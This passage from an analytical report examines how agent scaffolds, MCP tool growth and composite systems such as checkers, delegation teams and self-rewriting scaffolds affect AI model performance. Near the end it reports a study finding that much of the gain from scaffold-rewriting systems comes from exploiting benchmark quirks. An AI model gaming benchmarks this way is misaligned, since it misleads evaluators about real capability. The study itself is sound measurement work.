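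On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. This 28-point gap between its worst and best scaffolds was the largest in the study. Starace, however, had predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps. The gap was 26 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

A software defect makes the Claude figures uncertain. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's software library could not read. Starace patched the library, but the defect still affected 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. The errors arose in runs long enough that the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's context, so the affected runs probably involved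 harder questions than average. The true gap is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points.

How one treats these runs largely decides whether stronger models gain more. Starace fitted a regression that estimates each scaffold's effect while allowing for the difficulty of each question. Its coefficients give these gains in log-odds from replacing ReAct with planner-actor-rater, over both levels of difficulty:

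| Model | Lost runs counted as wrong | Lost runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With the lost runs counted as wrong, no model's gain differs significantly from Opus's, so a constant offset fits well. With those runs left out, Sonnet and Opus gain nearly twice as much as Haiku, but the strong models from Google and OpenAI still gain less than Haiku. Neither column shows the gain rising steadily with strength across all five models.

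The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the control loop with that of the tools. Comparing the two structured scaffolds with each other avoids this problem and gives nearly the opposite result for the Claude models. On the harder questions, excluding the lost runs, Haiku's scores with the two scaffolds differed by 26 points, Sonnet's by 3.5 and Opus's by 1. Haiku scored only 25% with planner-then-executor, below its 31% with ReAct, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater. As with R1 in OpenCode, a weak model did badly with a scaffold that suited a strong one.

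Starace had also planned to run the models with reasoning enabled, but turned it off to control costs. A separate planner and reviewer help a model more when it cannot reason at length before acting, so the measured gains may be larger than users would see from the same models with reasoning enabled.

With the lost runs left out, the gap for Opus was only 3 points on the easier questions, compared with 28 on the harder ones. Starace considers two explanations. Better scaffolds may matter more for strong models when the task is hard, or strong models may have had little room to improve on the easy questions. Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 all peaked at 84% or 85% on the easy questions, which suggests that some of them were too hard for every system or had faulty answers. A practical ceiling of about 85% would hide a scaffold's effect even if the gain were measured in log-odds.

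### Scaffolds tuned by another model

*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, had Claude Opus 4.6 revise a scaffold for up to 15 rounds based on another model's failures. It did this for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on five benchmarks. The paper reports that gains were largest where starting scores were lowest, but the pattern was not uniform. Qwen gained the most on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and on GAIA. It tied with GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, where both gained 18.2 points. It gained the least on WebShop, an online shopping task, and on the customer-service benchmark τ³-Bench, where it had the highest starting score, 93.5%.

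GPT-5.4's gain on GAIA depended on the search procedure. It gained nothing when a single scaffold was used for all 103 questions, because edits that helped on some questions hurt on others. When the search kept several versions and sent each question to the most suitable one, GPT-5.4's score rose from 73.8% to 87.4%, a gain of 0.90 in log-odds. Qwen gained about the same, 0.85, with a single scaffold. *HarnessX* probably overstates all its gains, because it reports the best round, measured on the same tasks that guided the revisions.

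In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) used automated revision to tune scaffolds for Qwen3.5-9B. They then ran the same scaffolds with Qwen, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on separate test tasks. On spreadsheet tasks, the gains over a plain command-line scaffold were 8 points for Qwen and 1 point each for the stronger models. In AppWorld, they were 21 points for Qwen, 16 for DeepSeek and −2 for Sol, which already completed 96% of the scenarios. On a chemistry task, predicting which ingredients would produce a given molecule, they were 26 points for Qwen, 25 for DeepSeek and 16 for Sol. This design favours a shrinking gain, because Ye and colleagues tuned the scaffolds to the weakest model's mistakes.

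Converting some of these results to log-odds helps to separate real trends from the effect of the percentage scale:

| Test and change of scaffold | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands for mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: +13.6 points, 0.57 | Claude 4 Sonnet: +5.5 points, 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified, *HarnessX* | Qwen3.5-9B: +18.2 points, 0.84 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: +10.9 points, 0.75 |
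| ALFWorld, *HarnessX* | Qwen3.5-9B: +44.0 points, 3.36 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: +11.2 points, 1.27 |
| Chemistry, tuned scaffold from Ye and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B: +26 points, 1.50 | GPT-5.6 Sol: +16 points, 0.66 |

After the conversion, the apparent decline for *HarnessX* on SWE-bench Verified almost disappears, and GPT-5.4's gain there, 0.74, also fits a constant offset. The other three declines remain. If the scores are treated as independent samples, only the ALFWorld decline is clearly larger than sampling error, and it comes from tuning and testing on the same tasks. The OpenHands and chemistry declines are each a little under two standard errors. The AppWorld gains neither rise nor fall steadily, at 0.93 for Qwen, 1.23 for DeepSeek and slightly below zero for Sol.

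### Patching a weakness or giving access

Some parts of a scaffold make up for a weakness in the model. These include reminders to test the result, task lists, retries and a second call that reviews the answer. Other parts give access to something outside the model that even a perfect model would need, such as a search index or a login.

Most of these experiments varied the patches and left access almost unchanged. For example, Hu and colleagues added five components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each on ProgramBench with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. File tools added 4.6 and 3.5 points respectively, although the agent could already read, write and find files through the command line. Subagents that studied the program, tested the copy against it and reviewed the submission added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Task lists and written procedures helped less. Compressing the history lowered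 the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded details that the agent needed later. General-purpose subagents also lowered both scores. All the components together added 7.4 and 6.2 points.

None of this gave the models access to new information. The gains came largely from better working methods, as two of the tasks show. When asked to rebuild jq, a program for processing data, the agent in the plain scaffold ran the original 133 times, yet its version passed only 25% of the tests. With all five components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the plain agent ran the original too few times, only 3 before starting to write, and passed 62% of the tests. With the components, it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%.

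Even strong models therefore have weaknesses worth patching when the task is hard enough. But a later model could learn how much to investigate, and the patch would then add little.

The gain from access to a tool should grow as models learn to use it. A weak model can do worse with a complex scaffold. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Claude Code lowered Qwen3.5-9B's AppWorld score from 26.8% to 10.7%. They attribute this partly to the small model's difficulty with a large set of generic tools and long contexts.

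If a scaffold gives a model access to a search index and also rewrites its poor queries, the rewriting should become less valuable as models improve, but access to the index won't necessarily.

### How training absorbs the gain

A developer can also make a patch unnecessary by training the model to do what the patch did. One way is to train the model while it runs inside the scaffold. *HarnessX* tested this with Qwen3.5-9B. After each batch of runs, Opus 4.6 used the records to revise the scaffold, and reinforcement learning updated the model from the same records. The training grouped all runs of the same task, including those from earlier scaffolds, and made the model more likely to repeat actions that scored above the group's average.

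This raised the best score from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49% to 54% on WebShop, compared with revising the scaffold alone. The difference is only about five tasks on each benchmark. The team also tested the trained model in its revised scaffold, so the result does not show how much of the improvement it would keep in a simpler one. Ye and colleagues cite a coding study in which training on feedback from several scaffolds did not improve performance in a simple scaffold excluded from training.

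*Harness-Zero* was designed to make the gain survive after the scaffold is gone. Its method has three stages:

1. An automated loop tunes a specialised scaffold on training tasks, then turns it into a private guide for a reviewing model.
2. The student model works in a plain scaffold with only a command line. Before each response takes effect, the reviewer checks it against the guide. It either accepts the response or makes the smallest correction that the student could carry out with its own command line. The reviewer cannot see hidden solutions.
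3. Ye and colleagues fine-tune the student on the accepted responses, then remove the specialised scaffold, the guide and the reviewer.

The student was Qwen3.5-9B and the reviewer was GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the student's success rates on new tasks from the same benchmarks.

| Task | Plain scaffold | Specialised scaffold | Plain scaffold after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
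| AppWorld | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

Someone who tracked this model only in the plain scaffold would record a 21-point model improvement, even though a specialised scaffold guided the training that produced it. Adding the scaffold's old 18-point gain to this would risk counting the scaffold's contribution twice.

Procedures transferred to the trained model better than knowledge did. The specialised scaffolds for spreadsheets and AppWorld mostly enforced routines, such as inspecting a file before editing it and checking the result. The trained model outscored the untrained model that had those scaffolds. The chemistry scaffold also supplied knowledge of reactions and code for proposing and checking candidate ingredients. On chemistry, the trained model recovered 18 of the 26 points.

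Ye and colleagues also identified 28 behaviours that the untrained model showed only with the specialised scaffold. On the tasks where each behaviour had appeared, the trained model reproduced it 82% of the time on average. It checked its chemistry answers with RDKit, a chemistry software library, in all 60 cases, but retrieved every page of a long list of results in only 21 of 53. Training had taught the model to call RDKit from the command line, but RDKit was still an external tool, so removing it would presumably have removed that part of the gain.

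Absorption also depends on how the training demonstrations are made. On the chemistry task, fine-tuning the student on Sol's own successful and unsuccessful runs left its score at 12%. When Sol produced those runs in the specialised scaffold, the student's score fell to 3% because it kept calling tools that were no longer there. When the reviewer saw the correct answers, 98.6% of the demonstrations succeeded, but the student trained on them reached only 15%. When the reviewer saw the guide instead, 59.4% of the demonstrations succeeded, yet the student reached 30%.

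One model can absorb several scaffolds, though with some loss. Ye and colleagues trained a single student on all three kinds of task, and it averaged 35.8%, compared with 44.3% for three separate specialists. Their main comparison does not test the trained models with the specialised scaffolds restored, so it does not show how much those scaffolds would still add. The students also trained on tasks from the benchmarks that later tested them, which makes the scaffolds easier to absorb than they would be for unfamiliar work.

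### Which tasks give a one-time boost?

Many of these results fit a hump-shaped curve better than a straight line. A model that is too weak cannot use a complex scaffold, a somewhat stronger one gains a lot, and a model that can already do the task gains little. On harder tasks, the gain peaks at stronger models. This would explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro gains almost nothing from OpenCode on repairs but still gains on whole programs. It would also explain why Opus gains more than Haiku in one analysis of GAIA, and why the newest of the four Claude models tested on CORE-Bench gained the most from Claude Code. If this pattern is real, d is positive for weak models and negative for strong ones, so a forecaster cannot estimate d on one range of models and apply it to another.

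There is still little evidence for a hump, where middling models gain most. Hu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both report such cases, but Hu's sample had only 300 tasks and Ye's had only 56 scenarios of three tasks each. The version of Starace's analysis that counts lost runs as failures also fits a constant offset. A hump can also be made to fit almost any result afterwards, unless someone first measures a task's difficulty and predicts which models will gain.

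For routine software repair, the evidence favours a one-time boost that fades. The leaderboard gains shrink in log-odds, the strongest DeepSeek model gains almost nothing, and developers have many examples to train on. *HarnessX* is the main exception, with a nearly constant gain, but it tuned its scaffolds separately for each model.

On long, open-ended projects, complex scaffolds still help the strongest models tested. These models may simply have become capable enough to benefit from them, so the result does not yet show that the gain keeps growing as models improve. Once models can manage such projects in a plain scaffold, the gain could shrink, as it has for repairs.

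For specialist work, scaffolds that supply knowledge may stay useful longer than those that enforce a routine. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 16 points from the chemistry scaffold but only 1 from the spreadsheet scaffold. Its chemistry gain was still smaller than the weaker models', perhaps because it already had more of the chemistry knowledge.

The case that a tool's gain grows as models improve is strongest when a task is impossible without the tool. If a weak model completes 30% of reservations with access to a booking system, a stronger one completes 90%, and neither completes any without access, the gain rises from 30 to 90 percentage points even if the booking system stays the same. The equation for tool gains does not apply here because log-odds are undefined at zero.

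## Does the supply of tools have a growth trend of its own?

When an airline opens its reservation system to software, an AI booking agent gains an ability without any change to its underlying model. If thousands of companies do the same, the abilities of deployed systems could rise at a rate set by how fast people build and connect tools. In the equation for tool gains, g would then increase with time while S stayed constant. The number of available tools has grown fast, but it is much harder to show that agents accomplish more as a result.

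### One adapter per service

Before Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, a developer who wanted an assistant to work with Google Drive, Slack and Figma needed custom code for each, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* MCP is a common format for such connections. The owner of a service, or a volunteer, writes an MCP server, a small program that wraps the service. The agent's software gets the list of tools from the server and passes their names, descriptions and required inputs to the model. When the model calls a tool, the software forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

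*From Glue-Code to Protocols* (2025) describes the aim as solving the "MxN" integration problem. Connecting m agents to n services one pair at a time takes m × n connections. With a common format, each agent and each service needs only one adapter, for a total of m + n. For 10 agents and 1,000 services, that means 1,010 adapters instead of 10,000 connections. A new service needs one adapter instead of ten connections, so a small firm that would not have paid for ten connections may pay for one adapter.

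A Japanese trade article, @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* ("MCP is no longer anything special"), presents m + n as an idealisation. Developers would never have built most of the 10,000 connections, so the real saving is smaller. An adapter may also work poorly with some models. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* points out that a server offers the same tools and descriptions to every model and has no information about which one is using it.

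### How fast the supply has grown

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted public tools on GitHub, where developers share code, and on Smithery, a registry of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Cohere's *Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026) drew on seven directories. Other sources report downloads of software development kits (SDKs), the packages developers use to build servers and agents. These sources include the MCP project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and Jones's slides, *MCP is Growing Up*. The latest download figure is from Anthropic, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*.

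| Date | Public tools and servers | Monthly SDK downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 4,900 tools | – | Stein |
| April 2025 | – | 22 million | Jones |
| July 2025 | – | 45 million | Jones |
| December 2025 | 10,000 active servers | over 97 million | Model Context Protocol |
| February 2026 | 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers | – | Stein |
| May 2026 | 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers | – | Cohere |
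| July 2026 | – | over 400 million | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | – | over 700 million | Faisal |

Stein's two counts imply a 36-fold rise in 13 months, or a doubling every two and a half months. Cohere's count is higher still, probably in large part because Cohere searched more widely. Stein began with 73,338 candidate servers and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and those without clearly defined tools. Changing these rules could therefore alter the count as much as a year of growth at a more ordinary pace.

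SDK downloads doubled about every four months between December 2025 and July 2026, then grew more slowly. If July's figure was 400 million, the doubling time from July to November was five months. Model Context Protocol (2026) put July's figure at close to half a billion, which would make the doubling time about eight months. The dates are also uncertain, since Jones assigns the starting figure of 97 million to March 2026, three months after the project announced it.

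Package downloads are a poor measure of how much people use tools. Stein notes that they record installations, such as adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, and miss servers that people use remotely. Counts of tool calls are a better measure. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, though this may partly reflect a low starting point.

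Some of the growth also reflects a change of format, since a company that already let software use its service could publish an MCP server without making anything new possible. Still, public servers can be an early sign of what mainstream products will offer. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own assistants in April and August 2025.

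The supply of tools also depends on the models. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, which summarizes the research, suggests that human developers no longer limit how fast tools appear. If so, better coding models speed up the supply, and a forecaster who adds a separate tool trend to the model trend may count some progress twice. Agents may eventually write the tools they need on the spot, and Stein warns that counting public tools would then stop being useful.

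### From reading to acting

Stein classifies tools by what they do directly. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for tickets. Reasoning tools analyse information or help with planning. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

| Class | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
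| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026, mainly because people installed more tools that control a web browser or a whole computer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools, and 14 human experts who each checked 100 tools agreed with it 81% of the time. The download shares are less certain than the sorting. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Someone who installs a browser server only to read web pages therefore also adds to the total for action tools.

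Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Finance has more high-stakes tools than the overall pattern would predict. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase that roughly matches the growth in tools overall.

### Why a count of tools is not a measure of capability

People use a small part of what developers publish. Software and IT servers account for 90% of server downloads. Companies' official servers hold less than 5% of the tools but account for 58% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as browsers, make up 14% of the tools and 45% of downloads. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* attributes the appeal of browser tools to the many services that lack a usable interface for software, even though browsing uses far more tokens than a direct request. One browser tool can enable more tasks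 than a thousand narrow tools, but it adds only one to the number of tools.

Many tools also duplicate each other. Microsoft launched and inspected 1,470 servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server. A tool named "search" appeared on 32 servers, and dozens of other tools searched the web under slightly different names, so the gains from these tools overlap, as those from Toolformer and WebGPT did.

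Adding tools can make an agent worse. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that tool descriptions and outputs take up context the model needs for the task. With enough servers, the model can run out of room before it finishes. Microsoft cites a test in which a large set of tools cut some models' performance by up to 85%. OpenAI advised developers to offer fewer than 20 functions at a time, but GitHub's server alone had 91. Outputs can be a bigger problem than descriptions. Most of the tools Microsoft tested returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5 could take in at once.

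Developers can reduce this problem by having the agent choose a category first and then load only the tools in it. Microsoft also expects each new generation of models to handle long lists of tools better. But finding the right tool will still take some effort. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), developers complain that servers do not group their tools, which makes the right one hard to find. They also report that the chat program LibreChat rejected a tool because its description was too long.

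A published tool may not work, and the user may lack permission to use it. Of 5,983 results that servers returned to Microsoft without an error flag, GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 as containing errors. Some of these calls may have failed because Microsoft lacked the accounts that many popular servers require. According to Model Context Protocol, developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. In July 2026, Claude's directory listed just over 950 servers, less than 1% of the number Cohere had found in May.

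Wider permissions can also raise deployed capability when the model and tools stay the same. Anthropic now lets an administrator approve a connection once for a whole organisation, which gives every employee's agent access on first login. Public counts don't capture this kind of change or include the private servers that companies build for their own systems.

### Counting tasks instead of tools

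Cohere tried a measure closer to capability. For each tool, it found the most similar task in O*NET, a US database of occupations, then used a language model to judge whether the tool could carry out the whole task. Only about 18,000 tools, or 2.6%, passed. Together they covered 1,380 tasks, about 15% of those that software could perform. The average was 13 tools per task, but more than a thousand tools matched a single task, generating images. Cohere found no agent tools for 419 of 923 occupations.

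This test probably understates what agents can do because it judges each tool alone. An agent can combine a flight search, a calendar and a payment service to arrange a trip, though none of the three does the whole job. Cohere found 693 categories of tools that perform only part of a recorded task. Cohere calls 2.6% a floor because its data exclude private servers. But the language model judged the tools by their descriptions, so some that passed may not work. The data also come from a single month, so they cannot show a trend.

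A better measure would keep both the model and a list of real tasks fixed. Every few months, testers would give the model the tools then available, with an ordinary user's permissions. They would record the share of tasks for which the agent can reach every service it needs, and how often it completes those tasks. The earlier idea was to run old models with new tools on benchmarks, and this measure extends it to everyday work.

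The share of tasks that are possible for an agent would follow a different curve from the number of tools. If every task needs three services, and the agent can reach each one with probability s, independently of the others, then the share is s³. Raising s from 50% to 80%, an increase of 60%, roughly quadruples the share, from 12.5% to 51%. But the share can't exceed 100%, so it must level off even if the number of tools keeps doubling long after every important service has one.

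### One model in 35 releases of a scaffold

A system can also improve through new releases of its scaffold while its model stays the same. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested this with Qwen Code CLI, Alibaba's open-source coding agent. They ran the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct in 35 successive releases. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 runs.

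The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%. It showed no significant upward trend (rank correlation with release order 0.208, p = 0.231), and one of the earliest releases reached the 39% peak. Token use did rise significantly, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The later releases had longer standing instructions and tool descriptions, and the model took 18% more turns. One release, which rewrote the search tools and changed how tool outputs reach the model, used 52% more tokens than the previous day's release and solved the same share of tasks, 26%.

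Chance could produce much of the observed 16-point range, so Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude too much when they attribute the ups and downs to real changes in the software. They base this on the two runs of a task agreeing 87.7% of the time, but the remaining disagreement implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's score. With that error, 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points. Chance could also hide a steady improvement of three or four points over the whole series. The time limit may have held back later releases as well, since they took more turns.

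The result contrasts with the steady rise of the epam-ai-run scaffold on the SWE-bench leaderboard. People who submit to a leaderboard are usually trying to raise the score, whereas Qwen Code's developers were building a product. Their largest changes included a new output format and support for more languages. Releases with a larger share of new features tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.438), though they also used more tokens. The study covers only one scaffold and one fairly small model, and it tests them on routine repairs, where fuller scaffolds have added little to the strongest models' performance.

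SWE-bench scores can stay flat while the range of actions available to agents grows quickly. An agent needs only the code and a command line to fix a bug, so a new server for an airline or a bank cannot affect the agent's SWE-bench score, even if it helps with bookings or payments. The tool counts show that agents can attempt more kinds of action than in 2024, but they don't measure how often a fixed model completes those actions.

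## What happens when the tools are themselves improving AI models?

A calculator will be no better next year than it is today. A tool that is itself an AI model improves whenever its developer releases a new version, so an agent that relies on it can improve while its own underlying model stays the same. Such an agent is a composite system, meaning that some of its tools are AI models. Composite systems usually take one of three forms:

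- In delegation, one model divides a task and assigns the parts to other models or to further copies of itself.
- In checking, one model generates candidate answers and another accepts or rejects them.
- In scaffold rewriting, one model studies another model's failures and edits its prompts, tools and control loop. The new scaffold stays in use after the rewriting model has finished.

### What a checker adds

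Suppose a generator's answer is right with probability p. A checker accepts right answers at rate s and wrong ones at rate f, and the generator keeps trying until the checker accepts something. Of all the attempts, a share p·s are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted. The ratio of these two shares gives the odds that an accepted answer is right. In logarithms,

log-odds(accepted answer is right) = log-odds(p) + log(s/f)

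A checker that accepts answers at random has s = f and does not improve the results. The table shows results for s = 0.9. In the last column, the system gets only three attempts and fails the task if the checker rejects all three.

| Generator is right (p) | Checker accepts wrong answers (f) | Accepted answers that are right | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 53% | 38% |
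| 40% | 20% | 75% | 64% |
| 20% | 10% | 69% | 41% |
| 40% | 10% | 86% | 69% |

With unlimited attempts, doubling p from 20% adds 0.98 to the log-odds, halving f adds 0.69, and doing both adds 1.67.

If the checker is a fixed set of software tests, log(s/f) stays constant. The checker then adds a fixed amount to the system's log-odds, and the system improves at the generator's rate. If the checker is a model that also improves, the system's rate is the sum of the generator's rate and the growth rate of log(s/f). For example, if the generator gains 1 in log-odds a year and log(s/f) grows by 0.5 a year, the system gains 1.5 a year. Its lead over the generator alone then grows each year by six months of generator progress. In the equation for tool gains, d is positive when the same model is both generator and checker. When another developer supplies the checker, g rises over time instead.

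Almost all of the checker's growth has to come from rejecting more wrong answers. Raising s from 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.1 to the log-odds, while log(s/f) can keep growing as f approaches zero.

### What limits the gain

A limit on attempts reduces the value of a stricter checker. In the table, halving f when p is 20% raises the accuracy of accepted answers by 16 points, but raises the share of tasks solved within three attempts by only about 3 points. The stricter checker rejects all three candidates more often, so more tasks end without an answer.

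Errors that both models share set a firmer limit. Suppose the checker cannot recognise the mistakes in a quarter of the generator's wrong answers, perhaps because both models learned them from the same data. If the checker accepts these answers as readily as right ones, f cannot fall below 0.225, and log(s/f) cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.4. With p at 40%, accuracy cannot exceed 73%, however well the checker catches other mistakes. After that, the system improves only if the generator improves or the models share fewer mistakes.

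The formula also applies to individual tasks. If the generator can never solve a task, p is zero, and further attempts only give the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer.

An experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, shows how much the gain from repeated attempts depends on the checker. They ran three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts per task, and submitted one of the five. When each model chose among its own attempts, the average score rose from 68.2% for a single attempt to 72.3%. When the benchmark's tests were used to choose, it rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. Those tests also decide the score, so no checker could gain more from the same five attempts. The models' own choices achieved little more than a quarter of that gain. The share was about a third for Claude Opus 4.6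 and GPT-5.4 and a fifth for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Stronger models may be better checkers, but the difference could easily be chance.

Delegation has a different limit, because every part of the system may have to succeed. If a planner divides the task correctly 60% of the time and the workers then complete it 90% of the time, the system succeeds 54% of the time. Raising the workers' success rate to 99% brings this to only 59%, while raising the planner's to 80% brings it to 72%. A forecaster who tracks the best-known model in such a system may therefore miss the part that most limits its success.

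### When do several agents beat one?

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that delegates parts of a mathematician's research to AI agents and checks their work. The user first agrees on a question and a set of goals with a project coordinator. The coordinator assigns each goal to a second-level agent, which calls on specialised agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewing agents look for errors, and the system marks the passages where their reviews stall so that the mathematician can examine them.

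The system scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems, the highest score of any AI system at the time. It runs on standard Gemini models without special training, so a new Gemini release can improve the coordinator, the workers and the reviewers together. It also uses extra compute for reviews and numerical checks, so its score reflects the extra compute as well as the division of labour.

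Zheng and colleagues also identify parts of the system that could improve separately. Its proofs are informal, and its reviewers can miss errors. Adding AlphaProof, which writes proofs that software can verify, would bring f close to zero, but only for statements that existing libraries of formal mathematics can express.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total compute, to separate the effect of how the agents were organised from the effect of the amount of compute. Agents worked independently in the first kind of team, reported to a coordinator in the second, messaged each other directly in the third, and both reported to a coordinator and messaged each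 other in the fourth.

The results depended mainly on whether the task could be divided. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms, which would raise a score of 30% to 54%. On web browsing, agents that exchanged messages gained 9.2%. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Independent agents amplified their errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams whose coordinator checked the results.

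Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that adding agents starts to reduce performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. If that is right, delegation helps less as models improve and then hurts, until testers move on to harder tasks. The threshold is uncertain because it comes from a regression that explains only 37% of the variation in scores on held-out data. With six benchmarks, it is also difficult to tell whether teams do worse because the single agent is already good or because those tasks divide poorly.

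There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well against a team that uses the same amount of computation. When one agent summarises what it has read for another, the summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the original text. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, build on this argument and test it with three model families on questions that require several linked facts. A single agent matched or beat the teams when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent loses track of a long context, or when the team can use more computation.

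Other comparisons at equal cost had similar results. *PACE* (2026) cites 5,500 runs by Ferreira and colleagues with 23 models, in which debates between agents often did no better than a simple majority vote over separate answers. These studies are evidence against a special benefit from organisation, but they do not show that composite systems are weak in practice. A user with a valuable problem can pay for more compute and use it to run several agents in parallel.

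### Models that rewrite scaffolds

A better scaffold could cost less in the long run than a team of agents, because it only has to be found once. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model that does the tasks also improves its own scaffold. It attempts a set of tasks, and an evaluation system groups the failures by cause. The model then proposes several small edits. The system tests each edit on those tasks and on a second set whose records the model never sees, and keeps the edit only if at least one score rises and neither falls. For the model MiniMax M2.5, the edits it kept included an instruction to create the required output file early and a warning to change course after 50 tool calls.

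Three models improved on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was GLM-5's on AppWorld, from 44.4% to 85.0%, and the smallest was also GLM-5's, from 52.0% to 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified. On the second set of tasks alone, those gains were 36.7 points and 1.5 points, and the smaller one amounts to one extra success in 66 attempts. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the second set helped decide which edits to keep. All the scaffolds also started from a minimal version, which left obvious room for improvement.

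In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine models each had up to 48 hours and 20 rounds to improve a scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which then attempted 448 unseen tasks kept separate for the final test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 29.7% with the original scaffold, 46.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol's version and 35.9% with Gemma-4-31B's, the weakest of the nine. It scored 47.5% with a combination of scaffolds that people had built for each kind of task. Sol's run cost over $500, while GLM-5.2's cost less than $40 and produced a scaffold that scored 43.5%.

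Most of the gain came from questions that required searching. On these, Sol raised the score from 11.7% to 44.5%, partly by writing the web-search and page-reading tools that the original scaffold lacked. On office tasks, it gained only 3.2 points. The benchmark exaggerates the typical gain because Huang, Yang and colleagues excluded tasks that did not respond to better scaffolds. They tested for this with trial scaffolds written by four models, three of which later took the top three places. The selection could have favoured those three, though they may simply be the best at improving scaffolds.

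### Transfer to new tasks and comparison with retries

A rewritten scaffold can raise a score without making the agent better at the intended task. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide each gain into three parts:

1. They give the original scaffold as much compute as the rewritten one uses, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. They attribute the resulting gain to extra compute.
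2. They disable any part of the rewritten scaffold that exploits a quirk of the benchmark. They attribute the resulting loss to overfitting.
3. The remainder is an upper limit on real improvement, since the audit may miss some shortcuts.

They applied this method to three systems that rewrite scaffolds. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. The averages for each benchmark, calculated from the published cases, differ greatly.

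| Benchmark | Cases | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice maths) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
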